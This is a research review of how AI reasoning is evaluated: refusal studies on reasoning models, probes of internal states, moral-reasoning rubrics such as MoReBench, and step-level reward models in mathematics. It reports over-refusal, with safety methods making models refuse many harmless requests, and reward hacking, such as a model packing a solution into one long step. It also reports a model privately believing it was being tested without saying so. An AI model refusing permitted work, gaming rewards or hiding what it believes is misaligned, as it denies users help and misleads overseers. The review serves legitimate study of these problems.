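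Another test measured the effect of the whole chain of thought. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning turned on and 32 with it turned off, and compared the majority verdicts. Reasoning changed the verdict on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Changes on up to 30% of prompts are too many to dismiss reasoning as rationalisation. But no model improved on both types of prompt. With reasoning on, three models tended to answer more requests of both types, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

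### Changes of stance that change nothing

Chains of thought about safety sometimes swing between reasons to refuse and reasons to answer. To find out whether these swings matter, Ri and colleagues took four chains of thought for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards answering, or neutral. The three models agreed on 64.4% of sentences and gave three different labels to only 1.3%. Ri and colleagues used the majority label to identify each swing.

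For every swing, the researchers cut the reasoning just before and just after it, then sampled 100 final answers from each version. For example, if 60 answers were refusals before the model raised a safety concern and 85 were afterwards, the swing moved the refusal rate by 25 percentage points in the expected direction. They counted the outcome as settled if at least 95% of the answers before the swing already agreed.

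Only 15% to 34% of the chains contained a swing. About 74% of the swings came when the outcome was already settled, and 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on it. Of the swings with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text implied. Real deliberation was therefore rare in these models but did occur.

Some of the swings without a significant effect may have had a small one, because with 100 answers on each side, a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually go undetected. A swing can also be reasonable even if it changes nothing. A model might raise an objection to its first view, find the objection weak, and return to that view. Under this test, that would count as performance. Even so, a rater who rewarded every "on the other hand" would mostly be rewarding text that had no effect on the outcome.

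### What safety training did to harmless requests

Ri and colleagues next applied nine published safety methods to the four models. Three of the methods insert reminders or checks while the model is reasoning, and the other six retrain it. None of the 36 combinations of method and model reduced both the number of harmful requests answered and the number of harmless requests refused. The table shows one of the larger changes for each model. Its last column is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so a higher number means the model distinguishes them better.

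| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Difference in refusal rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 7.1 → 24.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 8.2 → 32.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, PSR | 47.3% → 32.7% | 38.5% → 70.6% | 14.2 → −3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 28.6 → 13.5 |

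ThinkSafe retrains a model on its own reasoning after filtering out unsafe examples. RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk. PSR interrupts a model's reasoning so the model can check whether its text is harmful. STAR-1 retrains a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning from written policies.

The researchers conclude that such methods redistribute refusals without making models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The last column supports this for Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, but Qwen and Olmo did improve. However, Qwen also went from refusing one harmless request in 17 to refusing nearly half of them, so the improvement would not help people with ordinary questions.

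The reminders also reduced the number of swings in nearly every case, by more than 60% for Olmo, though they were meant to encourage deliberation. Training on the model's own reasoning reduced both effective and ineffective swings. Training on other models' reasoning made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, with AUROC falling by 0.11, but barely changed the number of effective swings.

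These rates depend heavily on the prompts, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard but 7.9% of those in XSTest, which OpenAI used for the over-refusal results it charted for o1. A model that rarely refuses harmless prompts on one benchmark may therefore refuse most of them on another.

### Is an early decision a thoughtless one?

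Some requests, such as the one about poisoning a neighbour's dog, are clear enough to decide at once. Ri and colleagues accept this and say an early signal is not a failure in itself. But their prompts are difficult, so clear cases are unlikely to explain the whole result.

On ordinary questions, how early a probe can predict a model's answer depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are far larger than the models in the refusal study. They compared a probe with an automated judge that read the same partial reasoning and reported whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the judge could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and judge for DeepSeek-R1 improved at nearly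 the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B.

Making models larger probably won't, by itself, make them deliberate more. In the DeepSeek family, larger models' answers were readable earlier on the same questions, probably because those models already knew more. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning often shifts abruptly from passing guesses to a stable answer well before it ends. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

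A predictable decision can also rest on reasons. A model does much of its computation while it reads a prompt, so it could consider the mother's remaining capacity before it starts replying to the daughter. The probe would then predict a refusal that was based on the details of the case, but it would make the same prediction for a model that refuses every request about another person's phone.

Early internal states can influence what a model does, at least in tasks other than safety refusals. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a probe could predict whether a model would use a software tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the internal state along the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and task. After a reversal, the chain of thought often supported the new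 decision instead of opposing it.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found much less evidence of early decisions in GPT-OSS-20B. A probe applied before the reasoning predicted this model's answers less well than those of models not trained to reason, on all but one set of questions, and altering the model's internal state had almost no effect. The paper suggests that reasoning models form their answers largely within the chain of thought. Refusals may be different, since Ri and colleagues found the same model's refusals easy to predict.

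### Where models decide to refuse

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning where a refusal becomes fixed. They gave four models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each, and sampled five answers from each chain. An automated evaluator scored how fully each answer complied. Scores varied less among answers that shared a chain of thought than among all the answers to a prompt. For some prompts, some chains consistently led to refusal and others to compliance, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome.

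This is compatible with the probe results. When the same prompt sometimes leads to a refusal and sometimes to an answer, a probe at the first token can't predict which will follow, because the internal state there is nearly the same each time. The high AUROC implies that most prompts had a fairly consistent outcome, but the reasoning may still have determined the outcome for others.

Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts per model and had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning ten times from each sentence onwards. The test of shortened reasoning seems to lack this step. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes nearly every time. Reasoning did influence that model's decision, but through accidents of wording rather than the merits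 of the request.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually as the model reasoned. This is the pattern to hope for after deliberative alignment, and the best evidence here for the method. However, the prompts were selected because the reasoning mattered, and GPT-OSS-20B differs from the imitating model in more than its safety training.

### Adding internal states to raters' judgements

A probe could show raters something the text doesn't, such as that a refusal was already very likely before the model mentioned the mother's capacity. Raters should then hesitate to treat that sentence as the reason. But the probe would not show whether her capacity had influenced the early decision. Testing that requires changing her capacity in the prompt, which needs no access to internal states. Probes are therefore more useful for checking faithfulness than for checking sensitivity to reasons.

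A probe also has to learn from labelled examples, and rote compliance is hard to label. A probe trained on raters' guesses about which answers are rote would learn to reproduce the raters' mistakes. Models deliberately trained to have known habits would provide better labels. Even for refusals, which are easy to label, the most accurate first-token probe was wrong about one time in eight.

Probes work better as a supplement when the target is well defined. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that can detect a running model exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

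Other methods are meant to describe internal states in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an internal state in text and another to reconstruct the state from that description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

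According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the method detected awareness of testing in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned it, but also in 4% of the ordinary conversations used for comparison. Because these rates can be so close, a rater who received a single description from the method would have little basis for trusting it over the model's own explanation.

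The need for these methods is growing because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including methods for inspecting internal states directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), however, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood.

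## Philosophers' checklists for moral reasoning

Judges who choose between whole answers often disagree because they weigh different things. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge marks separately as met or not met, so every judge has to consider the same things. Rubrics suit moral dilemmas well because a dilemma can have several defensible answers, so a judge can't simply check the conclusion.

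For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 dilemmas and had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for marking a model's reasoning about them. The model advises a person in 59% of the dilemmas and must act on its own in the rest. Each dilemma has 20 to 49 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). In one, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to turn back because Alex, the team's strongest climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. A response earns credit for considering that if the strongest climber is ill, the others may also be in danger, and loses credit for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.

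### Five kinds of criteria

The experts assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions. The table's last column shows how often the chains of thought of 14 models satisfied the criteria. A chain of thought satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.

| Dimension | What the criteria check | Share of criteria | Satisfied by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | The response finds the relevant considerations and states its assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
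| Clear process | The reasoning is systematic and well supported | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | The response explains how the considerations weigh against one another and lead to the conclusion | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | The response makes clear what the person could do and what would follow | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | The response avoids illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

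The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical process, but its figures for the individual models average 47.9%. The dimensions also overlap, and experts had to assign each criterion to only one. In the mountaineering rubric, for example, the observation that Alex is the strongest climber appears under "clear process", though it looks more like identifying a relevant fact.

### Scoring an answer

The formula printed in the paper doesn't produce the 0-to-100 scale that its text describes. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reused the benchmark and state the rule more plainly. In symbols, it is

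score = 100 × Σ(|w| × c) / Σ|w|

Here w is a criterion's weight and |w| is its absolute value. The credit, c, is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model tells the daughter: "Please don't read her messages in secret. Your mother can probably still make most decisions for herself, so ask whether she would like your help. You can also block unknown callers in her phone's settings." A short invented rubric might mark the answer like this:

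| Criterion | Weight | Result | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the mother can still make many decisions | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Weighs her privacy against the risk of fraud | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests asking her directly | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Notes that her condition may get worse | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| Offers a practical way to stop the calls | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Explains how to read the messages secretly | −3 | Avoided | 3 |

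The answer earns 10 of 15 points, for a score of 67. An empty answer would score 20, because it avoids explaining how to read the messages.

One of the benchmark's main findings is that models score higher on harmless outcome than on logical process. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a blog post also titled *MoReBench*, conclude from this gap that developers have taught models to follow safety rules but not to reason soundly. However, in the mountaineering rubric, both harmless-outcome criteria have negative weights, so an empty answer would satisfy them. If most harmless-outcome criteria work the same way, models would score higher on harmlessness than on logic even if they were equally good at both.

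Longer responses also have more chances to meet a criterion. To offset this, Chiu and colleagues report a second score, which is a model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of its responses in characters. This halves the score of a model that averages 2,000 characters and doubles the score of one that averages 500, so the corrected score can exceed 100.

Correcting the scores for length reverses some of the results. The researchers compared model sizes within five model families. The largest model came first in none of them before the correction and in four after it. A developer could therefore choose a different model depending on how severely the scoring penalises length.

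### Agreement on separate criteria

To measure reliability, Chiu and colleagues had three models respond to 100 dilemmas, and two experts independently marked each response against each criterion. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.75, well above the related figure for the MultiPref raters, who chose between whole answers. The tasks also differ in other ways, but it is probably easier to agree on whether a response mentions a climber's reputation than on which of two responses is better.

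The researchers then tested automated judges against the marks of one of the two experts, chosen at random. They used the F1 score, which here combines precision (the share of the judge's "met" marks that the expert had also given) with recall (the share of the expert's "met" marks that the judge also gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and averaged the two. They did this for each of the three models and each of the two kinds of dilemma, and reported the lowest of the five results. Scores for the 12 judges ranged from 73.7 to 77.5 out of 100, with GPT-5 the highest. For the rest of the study they used GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run on the test, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

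F1 and kappa are hard to compare. But if half of the criteria were met and mistakes were equally common in both directions, an F1 of 77 would mean that the judge agreed with the expert on 77% of criteria, a kappa of about 0.54. The two experts would have agreed on 87.5%. The judge would disagree with an expert nearly twice as often as another expert would, though the real gap is probably smaller because 77 is the judge's worst result. Random mistakes also partly cancel out over 20 or more criteria.

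The kappa of 0.75 measures agreement only on the marking. A second expert reviewed each rubric by editing the first expert's draft, so the figure doesn't show whether two philosophers working separately would have chosen the same criteria. The experts also had similar backgrounds, with 83% from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

### Telling good answers from better ones

A useful rubric should give better reasoning a higher score, whichever side it supports. To test this, six experts wrote low, medium and high quality answers to 30 dilemmas, each about 500 words long. The three levels were meant to resemble the reasoning of an average middle-school pupil, a college student and a trained philosopher. Five other experts wrote high quality answers defending the opposite conclusions.

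The two sets of high-quality answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which is not a significant difference. The rubrics therefore don't seem to favour one conclusion over the other, although a test with 30 answers on each side could miss a gap of several points.

The scores also differed significantly by quality. But *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the rubrics distinguished bad reasoning from good and had trouble distinguishing medium from high. This weakness is important because the instructions described medium answers as showing some understanding of competing values without fully integrating them. A rubric that can't detect that difference is better at checking whether considerations are present than whether the writer has integrated them.

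It would matter even more if developers used the scores as rewards. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn to earn high scores with poor responses. Its theoretical analysis traces the problem mainly to rewards that can't reliably pick out excellent responses at the top of the scale.

### Were the rubrics too narrow?

Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark underrates models because many of its criteria are too narrow. The benchmark's experts had instructions to write criteria that most good responses would meet, and to avoid criteria that fit only one line of argument. But one criterion required a response to explain that refusing medication would leave the patient's therapist with "an unclear path forward". A good response could discuss the refusal without making that point.

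Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite those that broke the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, which affected 44.0% of the criteria. The criterion about the therapist is now whether the response addresses the practical implications of declining medication. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

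The 44% figure is probably an overestimate, because GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three automated judges that Zhu and Lazar compared. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, all three judges agreed that 23.8% of the experts' criteria were too narrow, compared with only 5.8% of the criteria that models had written for the same dilemmas. Language models may be biased toward criteria written in their own style, but all three judges ranked the experts' rubrics last of 15 sources.

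The higher scores also left little difference between models. The five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely scored between 52 and 59 on the original criteria and between 94 and 97 on the rewritten ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, finished less than a point behind GPT-5.4 overall. A criterion that nearly every model meets may be fair, but it can't separate good reasoning from poor. Scoring the experts' low, medium and high quality answers with the new rubrics would show whether the rubrics can still tell them apart.

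Zhu and Lazar also say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person would get. The experts' own answers provide a rough comparison. If their average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 are on the scale the paper describes, trained philosophers trying to write excellent answers missed almost half of the available credit. Their 500-word limit may explain some of this, but the low scores still support the complaint that the rubrics demand more than a good answer normally contains.

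### Reasoning or recall?

Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics for 100 dilemmas, as the experts had. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics covered 83.6% of the experts' points, counted by weight, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89.0%. The same models scored only 68 to 72 when they answered the dilemmas ordinarily. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify most of the relevant considerations but don't raise all of them in an ordinary answer.

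But four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covered 81.2% to 86.2% of the experts' points. Llama 3.1 8B covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored 53.5 and Gemini's scored 71.9. If covering these points required much reasoning about the case, the small models should have fallen further behind. They may instead have recalled considerations, such as honesty, consent and harm to others, that people usually raise about a type of problem.

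The measure also favors long lists. Models had to write at least 20 criteria and faced no penalty for irrelevant ones, and the judge counted a point as covered if any item expressed it. A rubric written for a different dilemma would be a useful baseline, since a list of standard moral considerations might cover many of the experts' points whatever the dilemma. A stricter comparison, which used similarity of wording and covered all 500 public dilemmas, found a close match for only 53.5% of the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar warn that this method can miss matches when the same idea is phrased differently.

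The points that only the models or only the experts raised also suggest that the models relied partly on recall. Zhu and Lazar selected 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most unique points, and the models still raised 2.26 times as many unique points as the experts. But about 45% of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. Only 15% concerned consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 36% of the experts'.

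In one of these dilemmas, a music journalist must decide whether to write an article celebrating a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the experts' rubric included the points that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the other band members might be blameless. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included consulting an editor, which would be good advice in almost any newsroom. But GPT-5.4's rubric also included a point specific to this case, that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias their decision.

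Even a perfect list of considerations would leave out part of moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar distinguish finding considerations from organising them into a sound argument. They acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Justifications that don't fit the choice

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* analyzed more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. Automated judges placed 86% of the responses in the two highest of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, where the study places about 20% of people. The study also found that some models gave high-minded justifications for low-stage choices.

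Most models' justifications broadly matched their choices. The association between the two was 0.61, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The mismatch, which the study calls moral decoupling, was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3 model.

A mismatch measured this way is hard to interpret. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and someone at any stage could defend either stealing the drug or leaving it. Calling a choice "low-stage" therefore requires a further judgement about which reasons normally go with it. No human raters checked the stages. The three automated judges gave similar average stages, from 5.35 to 5.47, but they may still have disagreed about individual responses.

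The study also found that each model's stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next, and concluded that the models were not adapting their reasoning to the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because two arguments can rest on equally general principles and still depend on quite different facts.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* compared the reasoning models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave alongside it. It covered 200 dilemmas and eight models with readable reasoning. On 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model, the justification relied on a different type of argument than the reasoning did. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so a reader who saw only the justifications would overestimate how much the models relied on consequences. One language model classified all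 the arguments, so some of the differences may come from its own inconsistencies.

As an alternative to fixed rubrics, the same study asked each model critical questions about its own argument, and two automated judges scored the replies. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.65 if both judges failed a similar share of defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 1.0%. Failed defences contained more hedging, but the scoring did not separate evasion from justified concession, so a model could lose marks for admitting a good objection.

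### Answers that sound morally expert

Without a rubric, people often prefer moral judgements written by AI. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. In each pair, one passage came from GPT-4 and the other from a philosophy undergraduate. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68. Participants weren't told that AI had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

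Raters scored GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. Ratings for the other three, compassion, emotion and bias, did not differ significantly. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest, with a median overall score of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (choosing GPT-4 every time) to +10 (choosing the student every time).

GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324. After learning that one passage in each pair came from a computer, 80% of participants identified it correctly more than half the time, and most mentioned its length and word choice. The acts left little to weigh, so the experiment tested how well the passages explained a verdict more than how well they would guide someone through a hard decision.

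Other studies have found similar results. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites work by Garcia and colleagues (2024) in which people preferred language models' moral judgements and were only slightly better than chance at recognising them. Zhu and Lazar cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

Rubrics seem to measure something different from general appeal to users. Across the 14 models in *MoReBench*, rubric scores had almost no correlation with the models' Chatbot Arena rankings, which are based on users' votes. The estimate is imprecise with so few models, but it suggests that a developer who wants well-argued moral advice can't rely on users' votes to identify it.

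### Unwritten reasons and unused ones

Chiu and colleagues graded the models' chains of thought because these might reveal more than the final answers. But the judge was told only to decide whether the text met the criterion. A model can therefore earn credit for a consideration that it wrote down and ignored, or lose credit because it never wrote down one that influenced it.

The first kind of error may explain why larger models did worse before the length correction. Handoko and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning internally, while smaller models have to write it out. For several commercial models, the researchers could mark only a summary of the chain of thought, which Handoko and colleagues warn can hide illogical steps.

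Across the 14 models, the correlation between marks for reasoning and marks for answers was 0.21, or 0.47 with the length correction, and neither figure was statistically significant. A high mark for the chain of thought is therefore weak evidence even of the quality of the answer that follows it. This doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, since a model can reason well and then give a brief answer.

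Rubrics therefore measure argument quality fairly reliably, at least below the top of the scale, but provide almost no information about faithfulness. Handoko and colleagues propose using theirs to train models' reasoning. A developer who did this with the daughter's question would reward any model that mentioned her mother's remaining capacity, whether or not that capacity had affected the model's advice.

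## Marking each step in mathematics

Raters can use a rubric to check whether an answer includes a consideration. In mathematics, they can also check whether each line of an argument is correct, so most of the evidence on process supervision comes from mathematical problems.

Developers have a model write solutions with each step on its own line. People label the steps, and the developers train a process reward model to predict how people would label the steps in new solutions. They then use its predictions to choose the best of many solutions to a problem, or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

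Suppose a driver delivers 2 crates with 2 melons in each. A melon weighs 3 kilograms and an empty crate weighs 1 kilogram. A model works out the total weight in four steps:

| Step | Label based on the final answer | Label based on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The empty crates weigh 2 × 1 = 2 kg. | Correct | Correct |
| 2. There are 2 crates and 2 melons, which makes 2 + 2 = 4 melons. | Correct | Incorrect |
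| 3. The melons weigh 4 × 3 = 12 kg. | Correct | Incorrect |
| 4. The delivery weighs 2 + 12 = 14 kg. | Correct | Incorrect |

The delivery weighs 14 kilograms, so outcome supervision gives this solution full marks. But step 2 adds the number of crates to the number of melons in each, which gives the right total only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. With three crates, the same rule would give 5 melons instead of 6. Steps 3 and 4 also count as incorrect in the last column because each label there covers the solution up to that point.

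To rank solutions, developers have to turn the step predictions into a single score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that the first step is correct, and n is the number of steps. If the reward model gave step 2 a probability of 0.10 and the other steps 0.95, the melon solution would score about 0.09. With 0.95 for every step, a sound four-step solution would score 0.81 and a sound 20-step solution would score 0.36, so multiplying favours shorter solutions.

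### Right answers for wrong reasons

In their study of school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues counted wrong final answers separately from correct ones reached through a wrong step. Each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
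|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Imitating human-written solutions counts as process supervision here because it shows the model every step. It barely changed the number of wrong answers but greatly reduced the number of correct answers with faulty reasoning.

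A model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly worked out that he uses six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. In another faulty solution, it changed 30 boys to 3, repeated itself for several lines, and still reached the right total of 123 children.

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer, yet its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used such a model as the reward instead of checking the answer directly, the rate of wrong steps behind correct answers fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels.

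They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely helps anyone reach the right answer. In other areas, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

The step labels were also least reliable for the judgment that mattered most, whether a solution with a correct answer was sound throughout. Raters agreed on this 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, because most of these solutions were sound. Kappa was 0.915 when raters looked for the first mistake in the training solutions, which came from difficult problems. The 12.4% figure above is an average over raters. It would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a solution and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

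### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to harder competition problems on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. They knew the correct answer but had no reference solution to compare with. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Mittal and Arike later planted faults in this dataset to test automated judges.

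The process reward model then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

These comparisons were not entirely fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the people labelling steps had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly. The researchers then ran a second comparison with smaller models, training every reward model on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied labels instead. It produced one set for the steps up to the first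 mistake and another for whole solutions. A third set came from checking final answers.

Step labels gave the best results at every sample size. Whole-solution verdicts from the large model came second, ahead of answer checking, because they could reject a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to their precision. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so marking a whole solution wrong gives the reward model little information compared with marking where the mistake is. They think Uesato and colleagues found similar answer accuracy with step labels and answer checking because that study used far fewer step labels.

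The study has two limits as evidence about rote compliance. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the results don't show what happens when a model is trained to earn high marks for its steps. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the full dataset reached the correct answer, so it has relatively few examples from which a reward model could learn about right answers reached through wrong reasoning.

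The reward model could also miss a plausible mistake. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted five ways to return the same colour, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from. The reward model accepted the step and the resulting answer of 1/6, when the correct answer is 1/3.

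### Why reasoning models relied on final answers

Despite these results, developers of large reasoning models mostly used outcome rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct final answers and for following a set format. The hope, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, is that a model rewarded for right answers will learn the intermediate steps by trial and error.

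For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses, and the training method compared each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 responses were correct and earned a reward of 1 while the others earned 0, each correct response would have an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every part of a response receives the same advantage, so a correct answer to the melon problem would reinforce the faulty step 2 as much as the sound step 1.

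R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K1.5, another large reasoning model, also learned largely from whether its final answers were correct.

DeepSeek tried step rewards early on, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why the company dropped them. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. A learned step marker also needed retraining, and they wrote that it "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model learns to earn high rewards without doing the task well.

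*Logs of PURE*, the training notes for the PURE project, describes an example of such hacking. One way of calculating step rewards favoured answers with fewer steps, so the model put everything into a single, extremely long step.

The word "inevitably" may still be too strong. *Stop Summation* (2025), the paper on PURE, proposes judging a solution by its weakest step instead of adding up the rewards for every step. When rewards are added, several good steps can make up for a bad one. Combining step rewards with some checked answers also worked. In the project's logs, average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 48.3% with 80 checked answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000. These differences are small enough that they could be noise, but the figures suggest that step rewards need only a modest number of checked answers.

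DeepSeek still needed learned reward models, because many requests, including those for moral advice, have no answer that a program can check. It used these models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, since longer use risked reward hacking.

### Cheaper labels, different meanings

Researchers have looked for ways to label steps without paying people. A common method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. If most attempts succeed, the step gets a high score.

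This measures whether a step leads to success, not whether it is correct. After step 2 of the melon solution, most attempts would probably reach 14 kilograms, so the faulty step would score well. The method applies outcome supervision at each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains a step marker without human labels, notes that researchers use the name "process reward model" for both kinds of prediction.

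*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that automatic step labels matched human ones poorly, no matter how capable the model was or how many attempts it made. Letting the reward model correct doubtful labels during training raised its F1 score for recognising correct steps by up to 27 percentage points. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one source of error, which is that some bad steps get a positive label because a few attempts succeed anyway, for instance when the model later notices and fixes the mistake. Training on these steps is harmful because they act like incorrect steps labelled as correct.

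Some newer step markers write an analysis of each step before scoring it. Developers can use the analysis to see what is supposedly wrong with a step, which they can't learn from a score alone. But the analysis may not be the real basis for the score, as with the judges that rationalised their verdicts.

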